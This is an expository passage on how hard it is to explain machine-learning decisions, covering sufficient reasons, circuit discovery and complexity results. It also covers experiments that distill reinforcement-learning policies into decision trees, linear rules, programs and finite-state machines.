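Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked how hard it is to answer four such questions for three kinds of model. A *decision diagram* is a flowchart that tests one yes-or-no input at a time and never tests the same input twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case. A *perceptron* multiplies each input by a weight and says yes if the total reaches a threshold, so a majority vote is a perceptron with equal weights. A *multilayer network* passes its inputs through several layers of such sums.

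| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ inputs reverse the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most $k$ inputs? | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Is this particular set of inputs a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

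A shortcut for perceptrons is to rank the inputs by how much each one supports the decision. Suppose four inputs have weights 5, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 6, and every input is 1. To find the smallest sufficient reason, one fixes the inputs with the largest weights first and assumes the worst case for the others, which here means setting them to 0. Fixing the first input guarantees a total of only 5, but fixing the first two guarantees 8, so they are enough. The same ranking shows which inputs to change to reverse the decision.

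No such ranking works for multilayer networks in general, because they can encode any logical formula. A typical unit outputs $\max(0, \text{total})$. With yes-or-no inputs, $\max(0, 1-x)$ computes "not $x$", and $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$". Combining such units turns a logic puzzle with thousands of conditions into a network of similar size. The empty set is a sufficient reason for that network's output exactly when the puzzle's formula gives the same answer for every input, so a fast general method for checking explanations would solve all such puzzles.

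Someone judging an explanation of a network's decision can therefore refute a false sufficient reason with one counterexample, but a true one generally has no proof of comparable length unless NP and coNP are the same class.

The result for decision diagrams is more surprising because Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. People often choose trees because they are easy to read, and the path to a decision immediately gives a sufficient reason, but that reason may include unnecessary inputs. Dropping inputs one at a time, as long as the rest remain sufficient, can shorten it but doesn't always produce the shortest reason.

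Suppose a bank refuses a loan if the applicant's postcode is on a list, or if the applicant has both a low income and high debts. One applicant meets all three conditions. To explain the refusal, the bank starts with all three facts and drops any it doesn't need. If it drops the postcode first, it is left with "low income and high debts". That explanation is *irreducible*, because the bank needs both remaining facts, but it is not the smallest, because the postcode alone would have been sufficient.

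Counting is harder for perceptrons than for decision diagrams, but the difficulty depends on the weights having many digits. A computer can count quickly when the weights are small whole numbers, and it can closely approximate the count for any perceptron. Under the usual assumptions, neither is true of multilayer networks.

### Explanations restricted to realistic inputs

A sufficient reason has to hold for every way of filling in the other inputs, including ways that never occur. Excluding those can make the explanation shorter. Suppose the first two voters in the group of three are a couple who always vote alike. If we consider only the votes that do occur, the first vote is a sufficient reason by itself for the result of the votes 1, 1, 0, because the second vote will match it.

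However, limiting an explanation to realistic inputs requires a way to identify them. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a small decision tree that classifies images as "0" or "1". A set of pixels might determine the tree's answer for every image of those two digits and fail only when the remaining pixels come from a picture of a cat. Engineers can train another model to recognise realistic inputs and exclude such images, but that may be much harder than telling the digits apart and may need a neural network.

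Amir and colleagues proved that explaining the tree's decisions then becomes as hard as explaining the network's. Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision goes from P to NP-complete for both decision trees and perceptrons. For a perceptron, finding the smallest sufficient reason goes from P to $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Even if the model used to check realism is only another perceptron, finding the smallest change is NP-complete. Using a decision diagram for the check, by contrast, does not move the problem into a harder complexity class.

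The judge may also wrongly reject rare but real inputs, such as readings from a failed sensor, and the explanation will then not cover them.

### Why explaining a dataset can be easier than explaining one decision

Absolute guarantees often lead to long explanations, so many researchers ask only that the chosen inputs fix the answer with probability at least $\delta$. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, treat this and several related problems as one search for a small set $S$ whose value $v(S)$ reaches $\delta$. For the decision on input $x$, the value is

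$$v(S) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\left[f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\right],$$

the chance that another input drawn from $D$ gets the same answer, given that it agrees with $x$ on $S$.

Fixing more inputs can lower this chance. In the earlier example with votes 1, 1, 0, if all eight combinations are equally likely, the chance of a yes is 1/2 when nothing is fixed. Fixing the third vote at 0 lowers it to 1/4, because both of the other votes must then be yes. Dropping inputs one at a time is therefore unreliable, because it can stop at a set where removing any single input would make the explanation invalid, even though removing two together would leave a valid one.

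A *global* explanation uses the average of $v(S)$ over all inputs $x$ to describe which inputs the policy generally relies on. For the three voters, this average is 0.5 with no votes fixed, 0.625 with one, 0.75 with two and 1 with all three. Bassan and colleagues proved that the global value never falls when $S$ grows, so dropping inputs one at a time always ends with an irreducible set. On a fixed dataset, a computer can calculate the averages by running the model on the recorded examples, so the procedure is fast for any model that runs quickly. Finding an irreducible explanation of one decision is still NP-hard for neural networks, even on a fixed dataset.

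The tractable case tests an explanation only against a fixed dataset, so an explanation can pass without describing how the model works. Suppose the dataset contains a thousand photographs, and the exact values of a few pixels distinguish them all. Fixing those pixels leaves only one photograph to compare, so the model's answer cannot vary. Those pixels then count as a perfect global explanation of any model, including one that ignores them. A fast method for a fixed dataset is useful only if many examples share the same values on the chosen inputs, or if the analyst makes some further assumption about how the inputs vary.

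### Searching inside the network

The same difficulty arises when researchers look for a *circuit*, a part of a network claimed to carry out a particular computation. One example is a network with four internal units, which is small enough to examine completely. It receives two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

| Inputs $a, b$ | $h_1 = \max(0, a+b)$ | $h_2 = \max(0, a+b-1)$ | $h_3 = \max(0, a-b)$ | $h_4 = \max(0, b-a)$ | Score |
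|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is $\tfrac12 h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$, and the network outputs yes if the score is at least $\tfrac14$. Of the 16 possible sets of units, six give the right answer on all four inputs when the other units are removed. Two of these six are irreducible, $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_3, h_4\}$. A network with 100 units would have about $10^{30}$ sets to try.

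Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call a circuit in a multilayer network *sufficient* if it reproduces the network's output without the other units. They show that deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete for one input and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for all inputs together. The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow or the circuit is small. They also rule out fast methods that guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size, including methods that use randomness or fail in a small number of cases.

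A circuit that is sufficient on one input can fail on another. On the input 1, 0, the unit $h_1$ is a sufficient circuit by itself, but on 1, 1 it gives the wrong answer. A researcher who tests a circuit only on inputs like 1, 0 could therefore find perfect agreement and still be wrong about the network.

Several related searches are also hard. Deciding whether removing at most a given number of units would change the output on one input is NP-complete. The problem is also NP-complete if the researcher instead replaces the units' values with values recorded on another input, which is called *patching*. Finding a small *necessary* circuit, one that overlaps every sufficient circuit, is NP-hard. In the four-unit network, no single unit is necessary, but $\{h_1, h_3\}$ is a necessary pair, and removing it breaks the network.

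Adolfi and colleagues did find some feasible searches:

- A computer can quickly find units that respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every example in a comparison set. This does not show that the network uses those units in its decision.
- Testing whether the output survives the loss of any units from a suspect group is feasible if the group is small. With 20 suspects there are about a million combinations to try, however large the rest of the network is.
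- A *quasi-minimal* circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one unit known to be indispensable to it. The other units may be superfluous.

One way to find a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input is to put the units in any order and remove more and more of them. The full network gives the right output and an empty one presumably does not, so at some point removing one more unit changes the output. Repeatedly testing the halfway point finds such a unit among a million in about 20 tests. In the four-unit network, removing $h_3$ leaves the circuit $\{h_1, h_2, h_4\}$, which works on all inputs but fails if $h_1$ is removed too. This circuit still contains $h_4$, which it does not need.

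Adolfi and colleagues think that existing software finds circuits of this kind. They discuss an automated method that removes components one at a time when removing them has little effect on behaviour. Because the method is fast, it is unlikely to solve the hard problem in general. This would explain why the circuits it finds often contain unneeded parts and sometimes fail on inputs outside the test set.

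### Explaining a sequence of decisions

Understanding a strategy means following several decisions in a row, and each action changes the situation for the next decision. *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* (Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, 2023) illustrates this with a traveller, Yvette, who has to use a toll road. She has no cash and no pass, and it is sunny. Her policy sends her to a cash machine, where she withdraws money if it is sunny and buys a pass online if it is not.

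The weather doesn't affect her decision to drive to the cash machine, but it does affect what she does there, so an explanation of the whole sequence has to include "it is sunny". Someone who asked only about the first step would miss this strange feature of the policy.

The method of Selvey and colleagues starts with a complete description of the initial situation and tries to delete one fact at a time. After each deletion, it works out what the remaining facts imply at every later step. A solver then searches for values for the unknown facts that would make the policy choose a different action. If it finds any, the method restores the deleted fact. For $n$ actions and $m$ facts, this takes at most on the order of $nm$ searches, each with one copy of the network. A more direct method puts $n$ copies of the network into one very large search.

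They tested this on four planning tasks. In one, a robot with grippers carries balls between two rooms, and the explanations usually contained about a quarter of the input facts. With 14 balls, the robot needed 41 actions, and finding the explanation took 1,442 calls to the solver. The direct method could not handle more than four balls. For sliding-tile puzzles, they managed only a two-by-two grid, because they could not train sparse enough networks to solve larger puzzles and ordinary networks were too big for the solver.

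The method therefore limits the number of searches, but each search can still be too hard. It also requires an exact model of what every action does. It would not apply to Thompson's rook defence, because the next position depends on the opponent's reply. With ten possible replies to each move, even a five-move explanation would have to cover 100,000 lines of play.

### Hard in the worst case

Complexity results describe how difficulty grows with size in the hardest cases, so they do not show that any particular network is hard to explain. Barceló and colleagues and Amir and colleagues both list their worst-case focus as a limitation. An NP-complete problem can have many easy instances, and programs that solve logical formulas routinely handle large ones. Researchers can translate the circuit searches for a single input into such formulas because those searches are NP-complete. The search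 for a small circuit that works on all inputs has no efficient translation of this kind, if the usual assumptions are right.

Trained networks might also have some regular structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but say the evidence so far is against it, since current methods often give conflicting results or find unfaithful circuits. That evidence is indirect, because poor methods could fail in the same ways on networks that are easy to explain. In the planning experiments, which are a more direct but small test, the solver worked on sparse networks and failed on ordinary ones.

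Another response is to train the network to be easier to explain. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved that even getting reasonably close to the smallest sufficient reason is intractable in the worst case, though they noted that this does not determine how long practical heuristics take. They trained networks with a second output that marks the inputs the decision supposedly depends on. During training, the network processes each example again with the unmarked inputs altered. It is penalized if its answer changes, and also for marking too many inputs.

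These networks produced shorter or more faithful explanations than the methods they were compared with, much faster and with similar accuracy. But the penalty only encourages the marked inputs to be sufficient and does not guarantee that they are. Even in the strictest version of the training, an algorithm searches for alterations that would change the answer, and it may miss some that exist. Producing an explanation therefore takes little computation, but a user who needs certainty still has to verify that the marked inputs are sufficient.

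### Several correct explanations

Even a perfect search may return only one of many explanations. If 30 of 50 voters say yes and the rule requires 26, there are 27,405 smallest sufficient reasons, and the rule gives no basis for choosing among them. Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that global explanations can be just as numerous. Some functions of $n$ inputs have on the order of $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ irreducible ones. If the explanation has to hold for every input without exception, the only irreducible one is the list of all inputs that ever matter. For the loan policy, that list is postcode, income and debts, and it doesn't show how they combine.

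The four-unit network shows that the same problem affects mechanisms. The circuit $\{h_1, h_2\}$ counts the ones and cancels the score if there are two. The circuit $\{h_3, h_4\}$ checks whether either input is larger than the other. They share no units and use different methods, yet each gives the correct answer on every input. The network runs both at once, so neither can be singled out as its strategy.

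A circuit can also have more than one reading. One can describe $\{h_1, h_2\}$ as arithmetic (halve the count, then subtract 1 if both inputs are 1) or as logic ("at least one, and not both"). Researchers often test readings by replacing a unit's value with its value on another input and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Here $h_1$ can be 0, 1 or 2 and $h_2$ can be 0 or 1. Both readings correctly predict the circuit's answer for all six combinations, so this test cannot distinguish them.

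Larger systems have this problem too. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that different analyses can yield distinct circuits for the same language-model behaviour, and calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. Researchers must also decide what counts as the smallest unit of a circuit, and they usually assume that each unit performs exactly one operation. Two careful teams could choose differently and both publish circuits that pass their tests.

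A more accurate claim, then, is that the researcher has found *a* strategy that accounts for certain behaviour under certain tests. Whether that is enough depends on what the explanation is for. Either account of the four-unit network is good enough to predict its answers. But an engineer who wanted to disable the behaviour would need to know about both, because removing $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes none of the answers.

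The refused loan applicant is in a similar position. "Low income and high debts" is a true and irreducible explanation, and it might satisfy someone who only wanted to know that the refusal followed the bank's rules. But an applicant who acted on it by earning more would be refused again because of the postcode. A regulator worried about postcodes would do better to check whether the postcode alone is a sufficient reason than to search through many explanations. This check is quick if the bank uses a decision tree, but coNP-complete if it uses a neural network.

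## Experiments that translate trained policies into readable rules and programs

A decision tree is usually easier to check than a neural network, so one way to deal with an unreadable policy is to translate it into a tree, another set of rules, or a program. Chess endings were an early test of such translations because a complete table of results shows exactly where a rule is wrong.

### Correct rules that were hard to read

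Shapiro's *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983) studied a chess ending in which White has a king and a pawn one square from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. The goal was a rule for deciding whether White wins from each of the 209,718 legal positions with White to move. Shapiro used ID3, Ross Quinlan's program for building decision trees from examples. Each example contains the correct verdict for a position and the answers to a fixed list of questions about it, such as whether White can safely capture the rook. ID3 picks the question that best separates wins from other results, divides the examples by their answers, and repeats this on each group until all the examples in each group have the same verdict.

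He built 50 trees in this way, and all classified every position correctly. They had 96 nodes on average, counting both questions and verdicts, and Shapiro considered them incomprehensible. The statistics of the examples determined the order of the questions, which followed no plan that a chess player would recognise.

For the readable version, Shapiro divided the problem into nine subproblems, which he later refined with the chess master Danny Kopec. One is whether Black can delay the promotion with a double attack. Its tree is a single chain of six questions, the last of which leads to a smaller subproblem about whether the attack would help Black. Shapiro concluded that people can work through a tree in their heads if it is a chain like this with no more than about seven questions.

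The division into subproblems contained much of the knowledge. ID3 needed 61 examples to produce a fully correct rule with the subproblems, compared with 175 in one experiment without them. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples but no subproblems, the trees were right on only 72 percent of positions, while answering "won" every time would have been right on 62 percent. The unstructured trees were less readable but took about 15 percent less computing to run.

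Making the rule accurate took longer than making it readable. After four weeks of work, the structured rule was wrong on 1,918 positions, less than one percent of the total, and six more weeks of work reduced the errors to 15. Shapiro found those 15 only when a complete table of the ending became available, and then corrected them in under two hours. Most problems have no such table, and without one these last errors would have stayed in the rule.

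Even the unreadable trees relied on human concepts, because all 36 of their questions came from the structured version. Shapiro did not know how he would have attempted the unstructured trees without it. His work did not cover the harder case, in which no expert has suitable concepts to offer.

In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) studied problems so complex that they believed no effective human concepts exist for them. Their example was the chess ending with a queen against two bishops. They sent 13 grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves, taken from a complete table, and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three responded, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed this to the difficulty of the ending, but the other grandmasters may have had different reasons for not responding.

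The researchers also wanted a computer to invent the missing concepts, and began with a much easier task, recognising illegal chess positions with two kings and a rook. A program called CIGOL was given two positions that were illegal because the kings stood diagonally next to each other. The user rejected its first generalisation as too broad. CIGOL then proposed a new relation that held between ranks 4 and 5 and between ranks 5 and 6, which the user named "adjacent" when prompted.

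CIGOL found a useful concept in raw positions, but a person who already knew the concept had to approve it. When Michie and Hayes-Michie let the program accept all its own proposals, it usually generalised wrongly. The project ended while they were still testing CIGOL on the rook ending, so the experiment does not show whether a machine could find usable concepts for the queen ending, or whether people could learn them.

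### Copying a policy one decision at a time

Most later work has a more modest aim. It keeps the inputs as they are and fits a simpler model to a trained network's decisions, which is called *policy distillation*. The simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, is ordinary imitation learning with the network as the expert.

As with the imitation of Thompson's table, small disagreements add up over a long task. If a tree agrees with the network on 99 percent of decisions and the disagreements are independent, the chance of no deviation in 100 decisions is

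$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Agreement of 99.9 percent would raise this to about 90 percent.

A deviation might do little harm if the tree returned to the network's course at once. There would then be one wrong decision in 100 on average. However, a mistake can lead to situations that the network never met, and so to situations missing from the tree's training data. In the worst case, every decision after the first mistake is wrong too, and the average number of wrong decisions is

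$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37.$$

Researchers call this *compounding error*. With 200 decisions, the same calculation gives about 114, so doubling the task's length roughly triples the damage.

VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), deals with this by letting the tree make its mistakes during training:

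1. The network controls the system, and the computer records each situation with the network's action.
2. A standard algorithm fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree controls the system and reaches some situations that the network would have avoided.
4. The computer looks up the network's action in each of these situations and adds it to the records.
5. The algorithm fits a new tree to all the records, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action is costly, and the process returns to step 3.

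Without the weights, this is an older method called DAgger. The weights use the estimates of future reward that some networks learn in training. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated total reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the estimate when the network chooses the action. The weight is then

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the loss from the worst available action.

When a spacecraft is landing, firing the wrong engine high above the ground might reduce the expected score from 200 to 199, while doing so just above the surface might reduce it to 80. The weights are the sizes of these drops, 1 and 120, so most of the few questions in a small tree will concern the last moments of the landing.

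In the earlier chemical plant example, people had to decide how serious a missed shutdown was. VIPER gets its measure of seriousness from training instead, which is convenient, but that measure is only as good as the reward the designers wrote and the network's estimates of it. The formula also accounts for only the worst action. If three of four actions are equally good and the fourth causes a crash, the situation gets a large weight, and the tree may use up questions reproducing the network's arbitrary choice among the three good ones.

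Repeated consultation does seem to help. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that DAgger produced better policies than behaviour cloning on simple control tasks and simulated robots. The weighted version was the best on Atari games, but they could not use it everywhere because some training methods never estimate $Q$.

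VIPER and DAgger also require a network that can be queried at any time. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) presents a method for cases where only recordings exist. The method fits a linear policy, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs. Training rewards the policy for choosing actions with a high *advantage*, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and penalises it for departing from the network's choices.

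They tried it on a pendulum task with 100 possible actions, many of which had the same effect. Over six training runs, adding the advantage gave a higher average score and less variation than imitation alone. In a second task, driving a car out of a valley, small errors did little harm and imitation alone was enough. This agrees with the arithmetic above, since errors compound only in tasks where mistakes have lasting effects.

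### What the translation costs

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) converted ten trained networks into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Each leaf is an end point that specifies an action.

| Simulated task | Network's average score | Tree's average score |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a moving cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer: swim forwards | 355 | 355 |
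| LunarLander: land a craft by switching engines on or off | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLanderContinuous: the same with adjustable engines | 262 | 236 |
| Pendulum: swing a pendulum up and hold it there | −174 | −207 |
| HalfCheetah: make a two-legged robot run | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d: make a two-legged robot walk | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree for CartPole kept almost all of the network's score, but the tree for HalfCheetah kept only 56 percent and the one for Walker2d 46 percent. These losses came from the conversion itself, before any pruning. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on the number of leaves is probably the cause. Each leaf gives one fixed action, and a HalfCheetah action sets six motors. Even with only four levels of force per motor, there are 4,096 possible combinations, four times the number of leaves in the tree.

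Whether such a loss matters depends on the standard. Walker2d has no official threshold for being solved, so Ringer and Tokic set their own at 1,500, which the tree passes with less than half the network's score. The tree's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,061 points.

They then pruned the trees. Their most successful method counts how often each node is used, removes the least-used ones, and runs the smaller tree. If the score falls too far, the method restores the nodes and tries removing fewer. The CartPole tree shrank to six leaves with no loss of performance, so nearly all of the original tree was unnecessary.

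Results on LunarLanderContinuous were less predictable. The tree scored 236 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 leaves and 206 with 32. Each tree's score varied so much between episodes that small differences between trees mean little, but larger trees clearly do not always score higher.

Pruning nodes by how often they are used can remove those needed in rare emergencies. A node that handles a situation occurring once in 10,000 decisions will be among the first candidates for removal. In a test run of 5,000 decisions, there is about a 61 percent chance that the situation never arises, in which case the score will not reflect the node's removal.

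### Measuring readability without readers

Ringer and Tokic measured readability by counting leaves, which works only for comparing trees with other trees. To compare trees with linear policies and small neural networks, Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies of 15 types and measured how long each policy takes to produce one action and how many bytes its program occupies. They used these as proxies for the effort of following one decision and of reading the whole policy, respectively.

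Software libraries can run large calculations at once and hide their length, so Kohler and colleagues first rewrote every policy as plain Python with one simple operation after another. One of their examples drives the car out of the valley. From the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$, the program calculates three scores:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}\quad & 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{no push:}\quad & -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630\\
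\text{push right:}\quad & -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

It then takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at $x = -0.5$, "push right" scores highest for velocities between about −0.009 and 0.067, and "push left" scores highest below that range. The car's top speed is 0.07, so the policy there amounts to pushing in the direction the car is already moving. Extraction has produced a strategy in this case, but a reader still has to work it out from the numbers.

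Trees were more readable than neural networks when readability was measured by time, because a decision uses only one path through the tree. But when it was measured by size, a small network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy was best for every task. A small neural network gave the best balance of score and readability for LunarLander, and a tree did so for the Atari game Pong.

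The number of inputs mattered most. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, and HalfCheetah, which has 17, but none solved the Atari game Seaquest, which has 180. These versions of the Atari games supply the positions of objects on the screen, and a policy that works from raw pixels would be even harder to read.

Kohler and colleagues show that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier studies with people. The match is only approximate, because a processor multiplies 22.592 by 0.067 about as easily as it compares two numbers, while a person finds the multiplication harder. Neither measure depends on whether the reader understands what the inputs mean.

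Decision trees and weighted sums are very restricted languages. A *programmatic policy* may also use loops, stored values and longer formulas, so one line can express what would take many branches in a tree. Verma, Murali and colleagues, in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), searched for programs that imitate a trained network, using a template to limit the search. They reported that their programs for a car-racing simulator could drive more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to new tracks. But people must supply the template, much as they supplied Shapiro's subproblems, and finding a program is hard in general. Even a short program may take many steps to carry out if it contains loops.

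### A good replacement can be a poor explanation

Engineers can replace the network with a distilled policy, in which case only the distilled policy's behaviour matters. If they keep the network in service and use the distilled policy as a surrogate for studying it, the two have to choose the same actions.

The score does not measure whether the tree and the network make the same decisions. The LunarLander tree scored 233 against the network's 149, so it must have behaved differently in at least some situations that affected the score. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had fitted its training too closely and that the simpler tree generalised better. The tree is better at landing, but anyone who read it to learn why the network landed badly could be misled.

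The same doubt applies to an attractive result in finance. Dispoto and colleagues trained an agent to trade one asset using prices, volumes and times from an exchange's order book, then distilled it into a linear policy. The weights amounted to a simple rule: buy if traders are offering to buy more at the best price than is on offer for sale, and sell short if they are offering to buy less. Traders could understand and question such a rule, and Dispoto and colleagues describe its profits as satisfactory compared with the original agent's.

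However, an analysis of the original agent had found that most of its inputs were important. The agent might have been following the simple rule in a complicated way, or following a more complicated strategy that happened to earn similar profits. Comparing profits cannot show which is true. That would require comparing the decisions of the rule and the agent, especially where they differ. The simulation also had no trading costs, and Dispoto and colleagues call the rule profitable only under that condition.

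### Policies with a memory

Trees and linear policies react only to the current situation. A *recurrent* network also carries a set of numbers from one step to the next as memory. Researchers can translate such a network into a *finite-state machine*, a diagram in which each state represents a condition of the memory and is labeled with the action to take. Arrows show which state comes next for each observation.

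Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, built finite-state machines from policies for seven Atari games and three control tasks. They trained small networks to compress each policy's memory and observations into short codes whose units are each −1, 0 or 1. They then ran the policy and recorded which code followed which. Each memory code became a state, and a typical game produced between several hundred and 2,500 states.

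An earlier method by Koul and colleagues reduced each machine to the fewest possible states, which for Pong was three or four. Danesh and colleagues found the result nearly useless as an explanation despite its simplicity, because the reduction merges any states it can without contradicting the recorded behaviour, regardless of what those states mean. Four moments of play that look quite different to a person all led to the same state.

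They had more success with the large machine. They drew each unbranched series of states as a single arrow, so the diagram showed only the *decision points*, where the next state depends on what the network observes. Although the large machine had more states than the minimal one, its diagram was much easier to follow. The diagram for Pong had one decision point, which the policy reached once in every round before entering one of several loops of moves.

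The ball's starting position differs very slightly between odd and even rounds, and the policy used that difference to choose its loop. A map of the pixels that most affected this choice highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which would naturally be misread as showing that the policy was tracking the ball in order to hit it.

Danesh and colleagues then removed branches one at a time and kept each change if the score did not fall. In all seven games, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score. This left a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on what was on the screen. One machine for Space Invaders started with 102 decision points and scored 1,820 points both before and after they were removed.

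The games always started in the same way and contained no chance events, so a fixed sequence could succeed. The original networks' high scores were therefore no evidence that they used the screen in any useful way. The networks did not necessarily ignore the screen, since most of their machines branched on observations. Someone planning to use such a policy in a game with random starts would want to know this, but neither the score nor the pixel map would have revealed it.

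In the control tasks, which started from random conditions, the machines' decisions depended on observations. CartPole's machine shrank to four states and kept the maximum score of 500. It mostly alternated between pushing left and right, depending on the pole's angle and how fast it was falling. LunarLander's machines were harder to simplify, and one still had 184 of its 195 decision points after pruning. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, different episodes produced mostly different states. The researchers could not tell whether their method was inadequate or the networks had stored a large collection of separate patterns.

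Researchers can also describe a strategy without building a system that can carry it out. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, recorded agents fighting battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, grouped similar battles, and searched for formulas that fit each group. The formulas use terms such as "until" and "eventually", so they can express plans that span many steps. They resemble what a player would call a strategy more than a table of actions does. But they describe the recorded battles, in terms the researchers chose, and do not specify what the agent would do in a new battle.

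### Rudin's case for readable models from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to explaining an unreadable model with a readable one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. If the explanation does not match everywhere, it is wrong about some decisions, and a user may not know which. She concludes that designers should train a readable model from the start when a decision has serious consequences.

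The argument depends on readable models performing nearly as well as opaque ones, and Rudin believes they do, at least for data whose inputs already have a clear meaning. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 items of information, but a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately on data from Florida. Rudin also argues more generally that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple.

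Some evidence from sequential decisions supports her view. Kohler and colleagues cite a proof by Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin that a small decision tree can solve a certain class of mazes perfectly, but object that nobody had shown such trees to be readable. In their own experiments, LunarLander policies could become more readable up to a point without losing score, and more complicated policies did worse on Pong.

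The HalfCheetah and Walker2d results measure how much performance a tree loses when it copies a network. They don't test Rudin's proposal, which is to train the readable model directly. Kohler and colleagues mention earlier work in which linear policies, trained without a network to imitate, solved simulated robot tasks of this kind. For HalfCheetah, such a policy would have 17 weights for each of six motors, or 102 in all. Someone could calculate an action from these weights by hand and still might not understand how the robot runs.

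None of the simple policies solved Seaquest, which is a more serious difficulty. But the experiment covered only a few types of model and trained them all by imitation, so a better readable policy may exist. Rudin accepts that finding accurate readable models can take a lot of computation and expert knowledge. Her general argument also doesn't guarantee a simple policy for any particular task, because a task with many good policies may still have no simple one.

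Distillation is compatible with much of her argument if the engineers deploy the tree and discard the network. The network then only supplies training examples, so it does not matter how faithfully the tree describes it. Her objection applies fully when the network still makes the decisions and the tree is only used to explain them.

### When a tree with a thousand leaves is an explanation

A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 questions, but each decision passes through only ten of them. If the tree itself controls the system, those ten answers explain a single decision, even if some of them are unnecessary. A maintenance engineer investigating one bad landing could read the path in a minute or two and find the incorrect threshold.

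Understanding the whole policy is harder. Such a tree has about 21 times as many nodes as the trees that Shapiro found incomprehensible. Reading all its rules at ten seconds per leaf would take almost three hours and leave the reader with a long list of cases and probably no plan. The tree would explain the policy only if someone could group its branches into a few subproblems with recognisable purposes, as Shapiro did.

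The questions in a decision tree also have to mean something to the reader. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, built trees for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man using 16 features that a neural network had computed from the screen. One path tests whether Feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then tests Features 4 and 2 in the same way, and ends at action 7. Anyone can follow these three steps, but they don't show how the policy responds to ghosts or pellets, because the unreadable part of the policy is now in the features.

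A tree may be large only because its tests are poorly suited to the problem, as in the extreme case of parity. In the valley task, the boundary between pushing left and pushing right is a slanted line in position and velocity. A tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate that line with a staircase, and each step needs another leaf. An analyst should prune the tree and try tests that combine inputs before concluding that a policy is complicated.

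Some uses of the tree do not require anyone to read it. Each leaf covers a simple region of situations, defined by upper and lower limits on the inputs. A computer can therefore check each of the 1,024 regions to find out whether a landing policy ever fires the wrong engine near the ground. The answer is certain for the tree, but it applies to the craft only if the tree has replaced the network as the controller, or if someone has shown that the two agree in every situation near the ground. Proving that the craft will not crash also requires a reliable model of how it moves after each action.

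## Experiments that look inside the network for its strategy

A simple rule distilled from a trading network can earn similar profits even if the network does not follow that rule. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. Game-playing networks suit this work because anyone can check whether the network's next moves match the plan that researchers claim to have found.

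### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

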